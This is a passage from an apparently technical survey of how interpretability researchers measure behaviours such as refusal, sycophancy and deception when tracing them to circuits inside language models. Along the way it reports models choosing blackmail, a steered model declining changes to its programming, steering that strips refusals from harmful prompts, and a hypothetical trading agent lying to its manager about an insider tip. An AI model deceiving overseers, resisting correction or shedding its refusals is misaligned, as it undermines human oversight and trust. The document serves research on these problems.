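*Thought Branches* (2025) provides indirect evidence that the origin of a text matters. It replaced sentences in models' written reasoning and measured how often the models then chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models mostly had little effect, because the models tended to ignore or soon override them. Sentences resampled from the same model at the same point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The evidence is indirect because the models continued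 writing after the replacement, whereas a likelihood metric only scores a fixed text. Still, it suggests that a model's response to text it would be unlikely to write can be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Comparing next-token choices at each position

*What Drives Representation Steering?* replaces the comparison of two whole texts with a series of comparisons between single tokens. The prompt is the same in both runs, but one run has a refusal vector added to its activations. The procedure has five steps:

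1. The steered model writes a reply, always choosing its most probable token.
2. The researchers feed this reply to the model with and without steering. At each position they record the steered model's top choice, *y*, and the unsteered model's top choice, *y\**, given the same preceding words.
3. They discard the position if the two choices are the same.
4. Otherwise the metric at that position is the logit of *y* minus the logit of *y\**, and EAP-IG estimates how much each edge contributes to it.
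5. They average the estimates over positions and replies.

If the steered reply is "I cannot help with that", the unsteered model might have opened with "Here", so the first position is kept. After "I cannot", both models would probably continue with "help", so that position is dropped. The researchers also ran the procedure in reverse, with the unsteered reply as the fixed text.

This filter removes many words unrelated to steering. In Gemma 2 2B, it left 40,473 of 153,896 positions, or about 26%. It also guarantees a usable denominator, because each run prefers its own token at every remaining position. The logit difference is therefore positive in the steered run and negative in the unsteered one.

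The filter is crude because it keeps a position where steering changes "Sure" to "Certainly" but discards one where steering leaves the token unchanged and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.99. To check whether this matters, the researchers instead selected positions by how much the two output distributions differed. A moderate threshold kept 31,100 positions and a strict one kept only 2,423. The resulting circuits were almost equally faithful, so the result does not seem to depend much on exactly which positions are included.

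Length is still a problem because longer replies supply more positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, 83 unsteered refusals of harmful prompts supplied 592 positions, while the steered, compliant replies to the same prompts supplied 7,029. If each position has equal weight, the average mainly describes how steering affects the text of compliant answers, and the few words in which the model decides to refuse have little effect on it. Reassuringly, circuits built from only one kind of prompt and reply were also mostly faithful, sometimes more so than circuits built from all kinds.

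About 10% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. This faithfulness score uses the same teacher-forced metric, so it provides little evidence about whether the metric reflects refusal. A separate experiment on newly written replies is more informative. Hardly any of the highest-scoring edges led into the parts of attention heads that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. If the edge scores are right, steering should work nearly as well when those attention patterns cannot change. The researchers froze the patterns at their unsteered values while the models wrote, and steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average. Freezing the information that the heads pass along reduced its effectiveness by 64%.

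The map therefore predicted something about actual refusals that the metric did not measure directly. But the map describes how an added vector makes a model refuse or comply. A model that refuses a harmful request without steering might rely on other components, including the attention patterns that steering largely bypasses.

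## Behaviour measured by a direction inside the model

Answer letters, refusal openings and stored replies all tie the metric to particular words. Researchers can avoid this by reading the metric inside the model, as the coordinate of an activation *h* along a trait direction *v*:

$$z=v^{\top}h=\sum_c v\cdot x_c .$$

As with the logit difference, each component *c* makes its own direct contribution, here $v\cdot x_c$. The coordinate has a value on every run, whatever the model writes next, and it is differentiable. But the formula does not connect it to a behaviour, so researchers have to establish that connection separately.

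### Rebuilding the refusal coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used coordinates as attribution targets for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split the model at the layer where they measured the direction. They searched the part before that layer for a reconstruction circuit, the edges that produce the coordinate. They searched the part after it for a transmission circuit, the edges that carry a steering intervention to the output.

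For refusal, the researchers split the model at layer 15. The clean run processes a harmful prompt, and the corrupted run processes the same prompt with the component along the refusal direction removed at every layer. The metric is the layer-15 coordinate along that direction, summed over all prompt tokens. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, recovered 98.84% of the difference between the runs on 64 held-out prompts.

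This figure describes the coordinate, not refusal. Both runs contain the same harmful request, so the circuit shows how the model rebuilds the coordinate after someone erases it. The model may use a different process to produce the coordinate from a harmful request in the first place.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu connected the coordinate to refusal through a restoration test. The test used the 3,000 highest-scoring edges instead of the 699-edge circuit and measured refusal log-odds at the start of the reply.

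| Condition | Average refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Normal run | 4.943 |
| The 3,000 edges carry corrupted values | −9.734 |
| Same, with the layer-15 coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Same, with the whole layer-15 state restored | 4.943 |

Restoring one number per prompt token recovered 94.2% of the lost log-odds. Restoring the whole state necessarily recovers all of them, because all 3,000 edges lie before layer 15. The result also holds for probabilities. The first three averages convert to 99.3%, less than 0.01% and 98.4%, so the recovery is about 99%. In written replies, refusals fell from 93.8% to 20.3% when the edges carried corrupted values.

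The test favours the coordinate because the researchers chose the edges for their effect on it and took the corrupted values from a run without it. Restoration could still have failed if the same edges also supported refusal by other routes. The test does not show how much of the difference between a harmful and a harmless request passes through the coordinate. Researchers could measure this by replacing the coordinate in a harmful prompt's run with the one from a closely matched harmless prompt.

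Such a swap would also avoid setting the coordinate to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero need not mean that refusal is absent, because typical activations can lie far from the origin. In one recurrent language model, setting the coordinate to zero produced gibberish, while setting it to its average on harmless prompts produced coherent text. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. The choice of zero point does not change normalized effects, but an unrealistic corrupted value can still exaggerate the difference that a circuit has to account for.

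### Carrying a steering intervention

To find the transmission circuit for refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model against refusal at layer 15 and compared next-token choices with and without steering, as in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. Full steering reduced refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the steering could act only through a circuit of 8,000 later edges, refusals still fell to 9.4%. A random circuit of the same size had no effect.

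Joining the 699-edge circuit to 10,000 later edges, found separately by removing the direction, recovered 85.6% of the difference in refusal log-odds. An equally large set found by tracing directly from input to output recovered 71.1%, and the first connected circuit found that way to do as well as the combined one had 21,605 edges. The direction is therefore a useful place to divide the search. But the combined circuit passes on the whole layer-15 state, so its success does not show that the coordinate alone is enough.

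### How much of sycophancy lies along one direction

For sycophancy, the main direction came from persona vectors, a method that contrasts replies written under opposite instructions. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured it at layer 20, averaged over the reply's tokens. They then tested how much of the instructions' effect passes through this direction, using as their metric the average log probability per token of a stored sycophantic answer minus that of a normal one. The metric was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one, a shift of 0.397.

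If $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the activations under the two instructions, replacing only the coordinate gives

$$h^{+}+v\,v^{\top}(h^{-}-h^{+}).$$

The researchers did this at every token of the stored answers, then separately replaced everything except the coordinate, and finally the whole state.

| Replaced part of the layer-20 state | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| Coordinate | 29.73% |
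| Everything orthogonal to the direction | 48.51% |
| Whole state | 80.80% |

The shares for the coordinate and the remainder add up to 78.24%, within 2.56 points of the share for the whole state. They did not have to match this closely, because each share comes from a run in which the other part kept its sycophantic value. If later layers needed both parts to produce sycophancy, replacing either one would remove the entire shift, and the shares would add up to 200%. If either part were enough, replacing only one would remove nothing. The small gap means that such interactions were weak on average, though they could be strong and in opposite directions on individual questions. Replacing the whole state still left about a fifth of the shift, probably because later layers still have access to the sycophantic instruction in the prompt.

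A share of 30% is large for one dimension out of 3,584, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. Because the direction is an average difference, variation between questions or between words averages out, and that variation may account for much of the orthogonal part. The direction was also computed from replies that differed between the two instructions, whereas this test used the same stored texts under both, so some of the direction may reflect the wording of those replies.

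The 29.73% for sycophancy and the 94.2% for refusal come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that refusal has one dimension and sycophancy has many. The refusal test repaired damage aimed at the coordinate, while the sycophancy test replaced part of a difference that instructions had produced. Using the same swap for both traits would allow a fair comparison.

Steering sycophancy required few edges. Full steering lowered a judge model's average rating from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and steering through only 2,998 edges lowered it to 39.4. Reproducing the effect of the instructions themselves required a much larger circuit. With 9,776 edges carrying clean activations, the rating was 27.4, compared with 82.0 in the full model. With 99,979 edges, it was 75.1, compared with 80.5 in the full model. The edge counts are not strictly comparable because the steering circuit starts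 at layer 20 and the instruction circuit starts at the input. Still, the size of the steering circuit is a poor guide to how much of the model is involved when an instruction produces sycophancy.

### Good levers and good gauges

A direction can be useful for changing a behaviour but poor for measuring it. Suppose an activation has two entries, $h_1=t+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $t$ is the trait and $n$ is unrelated variation, such as the topic. The average difference between runs with and without the trait lies along $(1, 0)$, since $n$ averages out. But the activation's dot product with $(1, 0)$ is $t+n$, a noisy measure of the trait. Its dot product with $(1, -1)$ is $h_1-h_2=t$, which removes the noise. But steering along $(1, -1)$ also changes $h_2$, which has nothing to do with the trait.

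Under the usual assumption that two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$, the direction that best separates them is $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in their means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between this one and the difference in means, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best directions for detection had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. How well they steered depended on the trait. For truthfulness, they steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means when both disturbed unrelated text equally, while for sentiment they steered about as well.

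Attribution studies often use the difference in mean activations both to change a behaviour and to measure it. This direction can also capture features other than the trait. If such a feature differs between the clean and corrupted runs, components that write it will receive credit for the trait. Closely matched contrast pairs reduce this problem.

Successful steering also cannot show that a coordinate is the right metric. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if a direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ steer equally well for small interventions. But their coordinates differ by $v_0^{\top}h$, so they can produce different attribution maps. The paper's experiments are less convincing than its algebra. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors pointing in partly opposite directions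 (cosine similarity −0.54) led to similar sentiment ratings, which would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

### When the contrast becomes the construct

A study can become circular if it derives a direction from a contrast between two sets of examples, names it "sycophancy" and then counts whatever changes the coordinate along that direction as a cause of sycophancy. Any fault in the contrast affects every later step. The two sets often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, so *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats building contrasts as a central problem for steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study took both the instructions that produced the sycophancy direction and the definition given to the judge model from the same protocol. Agreement between the coordinate and the judge is therefore weak evidence that either measures sycophancy in a broader sense.

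Buchan's direction for disagreement, for example, lay almost equally within the separate regions of activation space for sycophantic and factual agreement (a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97). The direction came from contrasting agreeing with disagreeing replies, which averaged away the difference between the two kinds of agreement.

However, similar directions may still be distinct. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the directions for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B. It also computed each concept's direction twice, from separate halves of that concept's stories, and found that the differences between neighbouring concepts were more than twice the estimated noise. A measurable difference in direction may be too small to matter for behaviour.

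### A direction for giving in

A direction can also be computed from how models behave when they aren't instructed to show the trait. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight Qwen and Llama models 568 trivia questions and objected to their answers. The objection was a simple doubt, an appeal to authority, an expression of distress or an appeal to what others think, each in five wordings. For questions on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they computed the direction by taking the average activation before the model switched to a wrong answer and subtracting the average activation before it held firm.

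They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the calculation, and a better result than with shuffled labels. Only the three models with 7 billion parameters or more passed. They then removed the direction at every layer in two of these models and in a smaller one that had failed.

| Model | AUROC | Change in wrong switches, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
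| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no detectable effect, even though the direction was statistically significant, with an AUROC more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels (a threshold of 0.580). Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance but its statistical significance does not. The point about significance is sound, because a direction can carry information that the model does not use. The link with quality rests on three models, and only Llama clearly differs, because the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers did not run the test on Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720. They also used differences in means, so a better detector might have passed in the smaller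 models.

The contrast is also confounded by wording. Each model received each kind of objection only once per question, so the two sides of every comparison contain different objections. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer separated the two sides better than their shuffled-label thresholds, although heads that early cannot yet reflect a decision to give in. Directions computed separately for each kind of objection were broadly similar, which suggests that the main direction does more than detect wording. Using several wordings of the same objection for each question would test this more directly.

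Five technical choices also affected the results:

1. **Numerical precision.** Running a model in either of two 16-bit formats instead of 32-bit changed 10% to 12% of the labels.
2. **Withdrawn answers.** In Qwen2.5-1.5B, distress caused fewer wrong switches than simple doubt (odds ratio 0.41). Counting withdrawn answers as well reversed the comparison (1.47), though the reversed difference was not significant.
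3. **Wording of the objection.** Without a request to reconsider, models often disputed the objection itself, for instance by replying that they have no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of apparent withdrawals.
4. **Software for interventions.** Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition on 13% of conversations in the software used to remove the direction, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software.
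5. **Thresholds for attention heads.** A significance threshold designed for a few dozen layers rejected the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, although that head passed a stricter correction for searching 784 heads.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a 16-bit format, so the precision problem is relevant to their results. It is unlikely to explain differences of 40 or 90 percentage points, but it could matter for an effect as small as 4.8 points.

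### Testing a direction against its neighbours

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a more direct test of whether a direction deserves its name. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and another for utilitarian ethics, which judges them by the welfare they produce. Both came from the difference between an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction. They steered three models with each vector on moral dilemmas and had a judge model score every reply from 0 to 1 for its use of both frameworks. The specificity of the vector $v_t$ for a target *t* is

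$$\text{Spec}(t)=Y_t(v_t)-Y_t(v_{\bar t}),$$

where $Y_t$ is the score for the target and $v_{\bar t}$ is the competing vector. Comparison with a random vector would show only that $v_t$ does something. Comparison with the competitor cancels whatever the two requests have in common.

Asking for a framework in the prompt separated the scores by 0.74 to 0.98. In the main experiment, every steering setting had an average specificity reliably below 1/12, or half a point on the judge's rubric. The two vectors also sometimes produced identical replies. This evidence doesn't depend on a judge, which is important because a second judge model agreed only weakly with the first on Kantian reasoning. Weak steering explains part of the result, since most of the identical replies in Qwen also matched the unsteered one. But stronger steering reached the 1/12 margin in only a few cases, mostly in one model.

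The vectors' high cosine similarities, 0.85 to 0.90, explain this result. Their shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished the frameworks. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had similarities of 0.2 to 0.5, passed the same test at twice their natural strength.

The overlap would also affect attribution. If components wrote in random directions, the correlation between their direct contributions to two coordinates would equal the cosine similarity of those coordinates' directions. With a similarity of 0.9, the "Kantian" and "utilitarian" attribution maps would look nearly the same.

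Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's sycophancy direction avoids part of this problem because it contrasts two opposite instructions, so the effect of asking the model to adopt a character largely cancels out. The direction still mixes warmth, praise and agreement if the sycophantic instruction encourages all three. Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate directions for sycophantic agreement and praise would make good comparisons. Researchers could compute an attribution map for each, then check whether disabling the top edges for agreement reduces agreement with false claims more than disabling the top edges for praise does.

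## Sycophancy measured by ratings of whole replies

A rater who reads a whole reply can notice flattery in any wording, or a correction buried under compliments, so ratings capture sycophancy more fully than metrics based on answer letters, stored texts or directions. But ratings are the hardest metric to use for attribution, because the model must generate new text after every change to it and ratings have no direct gradient.

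### The trait score

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's sycophancy direction comes from the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. That paper also introduced a rating method that later studies have adopted. A judge model is given the question, the reply and a definition of the trait, and is prompted for a number from 0 to 100. The trait score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

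*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used this score for six traits, including sycophancy, humour and evil. Each result averages 200 replies, half written under instructions to show the trait and half under neutral instructions, and the whole procedure was run five times. A second rating, from 0 to 100, measures coherence. Strong steering made the text incoherent but hardly changed accuracy on exam questions, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the damage. A trait score can also fail to reveal it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that judges may mistake incoherent text for the target behaviour, for instance by scoring nonsense as hallucination.

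Izawa and colleagues looked for the attention heads that contribute most to each trait direction, then used the trait score to test them. In each of their two main models, three heads in a single layer ranked highest for all six traits. Trait scores in Qwen2.5-7B fell sharply when they set the highest-ranking heads to zero one after another, but not when they did the same to random heads. Because the same heads also mattered for humour and evil, the heads more likely carry style in general, or whatever character the instructions describe, than sycophancy in particular. If Izawa and colleagues had rated only sycophancy, they might have called these "sycophancy heads".

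### Agreement with human raters

How well judge models agree with people depends on the trait and on how different the replies are. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used the same kind of trait judge and asked two people which of two replies was more sycophantic. One person agreed with the judge on 27 of 30 pairs and the other on 28. However, each pair contained one reply the judge had rated below 20 and one it had rated above 70, so the test doesn't show whether the judge can detect smaller differences, such as the change from 50 to 53 that patching a single head might cause.

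In *PERSONA* (2026), the judge's ratings of 200 replies, chosen to cover the whole range of trait expression, correlated at 0.91 with those of human experts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found much weaker agreement. On 300 replies, the correlation between people and judges was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the trait closest to sycophancy. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. Averaging over prompts would also help an attribution study if the judge's errors are random.

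People also disagree with each other. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), two people gave the same answer to yes/no questions about a conversation 72.9% of the time, while the judge and a person agreed 79.0% of the time. These rates would result if people were right about 84% of the time, the judge was right about 93% of the time, and their errors were independent. But agreement also rises if the judge and the people make the same mistake, such as taking warmth for flattery.

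### The Social Sycophancy Scale

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* applies test-construction methods to this problem. Its developers drew nine possible aspects of sycophancy from dictionary definitions and earlier research, then wrote 30 statements about them. In three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated how well such statements described the chatbot, from 1 to 5. Factor analysis, which groups statements that people rate similarly, reduced the list to eight statements in three groups.

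The developers tested the scale on chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Three judge models rated 838 conversations with these chatbots. The table shows how much higher the flattering chatbots scored than the challenging ones.

| Factor | What the statements describe | Gap, people (two studies) | Gap, judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 1.76 and 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 |
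| Obsequiousness | excessive flattery, eagerness to please, seeking favour | 1.65 and 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 |
| Excitement | enthusiasm about the conversation and the user | 0.42 and 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 |

The scale is reasonably reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent ratings are across the statements, was 0.86 in the second study and 0.83 in the third. A general factor common to all eight statements accounted for 70% and 61% of the variance in total scores, which supports reporting a total as well as three separate scores.

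The gaps are convergent evidence, since the score rises when researchers induce the trait. But the comparison chatbot was told to challenge the user, so the gaps may partly measure agreement of any kind. Because the three statements about agreement don't mention whether the user was right, a chatbot that supports a correct view can score as high on them as one that supports a mistake. Buchan's dual-stance test exposed the same problem in steering.

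The discriminant evidence is weakest for excitement, which correlated at 0.45 with perceived empathy in both studies but only at 0.26 to 0.37 with the other two factors of its own scale. Excitement correlated positively with trust in the chatbot (0.24 and 0.25) and obsequiousness correlated negatively (−0.26 and −0.34), so the total score was almost unrelated to trust. An attribution study that used the total could miss an attention head that raises one factor and lowers another. Separate attribution maps for the three factors would avoid this.

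The judge models seem to separate the factors less well than people do. People's ratings of the two chatbots differed only slightly on excitement, while the judges' ratings differed about five times as much, nearly as much as on the other factors. The judges' ratings on every statement may reflect a general impression of each chatbot, as with the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's example.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, rate warmth separately from sycophancy. A simulated user talks to a model over ten turns, and a judge gives one score from 1 to 4 for sycophancy and another for failing to acknowledge the user's feelings and choices. On held-out conversations, the judge's agreement with human labels on the two scores was 0.63 and 0.66 (weighted kappa). Telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first reduced its rate of sycophantic conversations from 64.4% to 7.4%,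 but raised its failure rate on the second score from 5.5% to 41.8%. If a single rating treats warmth as sycophancy, a patch that only makes the model colder will appear to make it less sycophantic.

### Averages and cut-offs

Nobody has shown that the step from 20 to 30 on the trait score is as large as the step from 70 to 80, although the score looks like a percentage. There is better evidence for the order of scores than for their spacing. In *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), people and judge models used different parts of the rating scale but agreed more closely on which users showed more of a trait. *PERSONA* reports that its judges matched the size of human ratings as well as their order, but people and judges could both be using a scale with unequal steps.

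Steering roughly halved the average rating in Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study, but sycophancy itself did not necessarily fall by half, since that conclusion requires a ratio scale. Even comparing two averages assumes that equal steps in the rating reflect equal differences in sycophancy. In this invented example, all four unpatched replies are rated 30.

| Summary | Patch A: 50, 50, 50, 50 | Patch B: 15, 15, 90, 90 |
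|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 50 | 52.5 |
| Average of the square roots | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Share rated 80 or higher | 0% | 50% |
| Share rated above the unpatched reply | 100% | 50% |

Patch B has the higher average rating, but patch A has the higher average after taking the square root of each rating, even though this preserves their order. The two shares depend only on order, so no increasing transformation changes them as long as the cut-off is transformed in the same way. But they measure different things. Patch A makes every reply somewhat more sycophantic, while patch B makes half of them extremely sycophantic.

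Sankaranarayanan and colleagues counted only replies with top marks on every criterion. This avoids assumptions about the distances between ratings, but a patch that moves every reply from the lowest rating to the middle one scores zero. The count also doesn't show whether a reply failed because the behaviour stayed the same or because the text lost its fluency, and it could be either. Pulipaka and colleagues counted any rating of 2 or more as a failure, which hides changes in severity. About a third of sycophancy failures were rated 3 or 4 under the ordinary prompt, but only 7% were under the accuracy prompt. Reporting the share of replies at each rating would preserve this information without assuming that the ratings are evenly spaced.

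### The gradient of an expected rating

A gradient can be calculated through the judge, but it doesn't reach the model that wrote the reply, because that model produced the tokens by discrete choices. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a judge's probability-weighted rating as a differentiable metric to study the judge itself. *Grad2Reward* (2026) calculates how strongly each token of a reply influences the judge's decision.

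The average rating over all the replies a model might write does change smoothly. Let $P_a(r)$ be the probability of reply *r* when an internal activation has the value *a*, and let $R(r)$ be its rating. The expected rating is

$$J(a)=\sum_r P_a(r)\,R(r).$$

The rating of a given text does not depend on *a*, so only the probabilities change. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_r R(r)\,\nabla P_a(r)=\sum_r P_a(r)\,R(r)\,\nabla\log P_a(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(r)\,\nabla\log P_a(r)\big].$$

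A researcher can estimate this by sampling replies, multiplying each rating by the gradient of that reply's log probability, and averaging the products. Statisticians call this method the score-function estimator, where "score" means the gradient of the log probability, not the rating. The judge does not have to be differentiable, so it could be a person.

The estimator is correct on average but noisy. Suppose a model writes a flattering reply, rated 80, with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes a candid one, rated 20. Suppose also that a small increase in *a* raises the log-odds of flattery by the same amount. The gradient of the log probability with respect to *a* is then 0.9 for the flattering reply and −0.1 for the candid one, so a flattering sample contributes 80 × 0.9 = 72 and a candid one contributes 20 × (−0.1) = −2. Their probability-weighted average is the true gradient, 5.4.

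With ten sampled replies, there is a 35% chance that none is flattering, in which case the estimate is −2, which has the wrong sign. The standard deviation of a single product is 22.2, so reducing the standard error to 10% of the true gradient takes about 1,690 replies.

Subtracting a constant from every rating can reduce the number of replies needed. It does not change the expected value, because probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log P$ is zero. With the average rating of 26 as the constant, the two products become 48.6 and 0.6, and about 710 replies are enough. Real replies are usually noisier than this example because every token adds to the gradient of the log probability, including tokens unrelated to flattery.

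Exact patching with ratings takes much more compute. If a patch raises the probability of flattery from 10% to 20%, the average rating rises by 6 points. Measuring that rise with a standard error of 10% of its size takes about 2,500 replies with the patch and 2,500 without it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one would require more than 2.5 million replies. The score-function estimator can use one set of replies for all heads, because a backward pass gives every head's gradient at once. However, it gives only a local slope, so it shares the errors of attribution patching, including saturation if the model almost never flatters in the run where the researcher takes the gradient.

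Two recent methods use ratings in this way, though for other kinds of attribution. *Bergson* (2026), a software library, traces behaviour to training examples by sampling several replies to a prompt and having a judge rate them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use judge scores to find which weight changes between two versions of a model matter for a behaviour, and apply the method to refusal. For each prompt, they subtract the average rating from each reply's rating and divide by the standard deviation. This reduces noise but discards how much the ratings vary within each prompt. A pair of replies rated 49 and 51 gets the same normalized values as a pair rated 20 and 80, so prompts on which sycophancy hardly varies can count as much as prompts on which it varies a lot.

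For most studies, it is more practical to use a differentiable metric to find candidate components and then test the best ones with ratings, as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did.

### Answer letters and free text

The easiest alternative to a rating is a question with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed trait directions from such questions by subtracting activations at one answer letter from those at the other. They measured the effect of steering by the probability of the letter that shows the behaviour, and had GPT-4 rate open-ended replies from 1 to 10.

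The two metrics gave different results for sycophancy. In the 13B model, the average probability of the sycophantic letter was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the direction and 0.56 after subtracting it, but the ratings of free replies moved the intended way in both cases. By contrast, fine-tuning the 7B model on the letters worked on new A/B questions, but for sycophancy the effect did not carry over to free text.

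In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to one's programming. A steered Llama 2 model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the prompt listed the options, but declined the same change when the prompt did not. They proposed comparing the likelihoods of stored replies to open questions instead. By that measure, the sycophancy direction had almost no effect. But the stored replies for this test were truthful and false statements, so the result mainly shows that the direction did not affect truthfulness.

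They also found that rating a single reply can miss how likely the model was to give a different one. They steered a model toward short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" both had a probability of 0.39. Rating several sampled replies would show that the model was nearly as likely to choose the other option, but it would take more work.

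Later comparisons give more support to measuring with answer letters. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the same method of computing directions did best on most datasets in both formats. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering settings for four models using A/B questions, then had a judge rate free replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which ones came from steered models.

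| Behaviour | Steered against | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The effect carried over for sycophancy whether Raj steered toward or against it, but for refusal only when Raj steered against it. Hallucination increased with steering in either direction, perhaps because steering damaged the replies or because the judge mistook damage for hallucination. Raj did not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings, so we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the table.

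All these studies tested whether steering works in both formats, but none tested whether the unsteered model uses the same heads for both. Researchers could check this by ranking heads by their effect on the answer letters, disabling the top few, and rating the model's free replies. This would take only a few interventions, so the number of ratings would be manageable.

### Judge errors in an attribution map

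A judge's error affects an attribution map only if it changes when the researcher patches the model. If a judge rates every reply 10 points too high, the error disappears when the rating without the patch is subtracted from the rating with it. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini's ratings of social sycophancy were closer to human ratings for its own replies than for those of Gemini 3 Flash, which it calls self-preference. In an attribution study, the same model writes the replies in both runs, so this bias may also partly cancel. It matters mainly if the patch makes the model's writing more or less like the judge's own.

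A judge's bias about length does not cancel out if the patch changes the length of the reply. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to the sycophancy rating for every 100 words, whatever they contain. If disabling a head shortens replies from 300 words to 100, the rating falls by 6 points and the head appears to cause sycophancy. Tone can have the same effect. If a judge treats enthusiasm as a sign of flattery, heads that produce exclamation marks or friendly openings will rank highly, even if they don't affect whether the model corrects the user.

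Researchers can check for these errors before patching by writing several versions of each reply, with the same judgement but different lengths and tones, and having the judge model rate them all. If the ratings differ by as much as the effects in the attribution map, the map may reflect length or tone. Adding a second judge is a weaker check, because two judge models can share a preference.

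## Deception measured against what the model believes

An AI trading agent receives a confidential tip, buys shares, and tells its manager, "I based the trade on public information." This is a lie if the agent knows it is false and wants the manager to believe it. It is a mistake if the agent has lost track of the tip in a long conversation, and more like a line in a play if the agent takes the exchange for fiction. Neither the tokens nor a rating of the reply can separate these cases, because the words are the same in each. A metric for deception therefore needs evidence about the model's beliefs and aims, which researchers have to infer.

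### What counts as lying or deceiving

The loosest definition of deception is based only on effects and doesn't require the AI to have beliefs of its own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, traces it to a 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, who define deception as an AI systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

Other definitions are stricter. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, also require that the speaker intend the listener to accept it as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. The table applies these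 three definitions to the trading agent.

| What the agent does | Lie (belief only) | Lie (belief and intent) | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the tip to keep its gains | yes | yes | yes |
| Denies the tip because it has lost track of it | no | no | no |
| Denies the tip out of a trained habit, though it knows better | yes | unclear | no |
| Denies the tip to a manager who, as it knows, has seen the tip | yes | no | no |
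| Mentions only the favourable public reports, so that the manager suspects nothing | no | no | yes |

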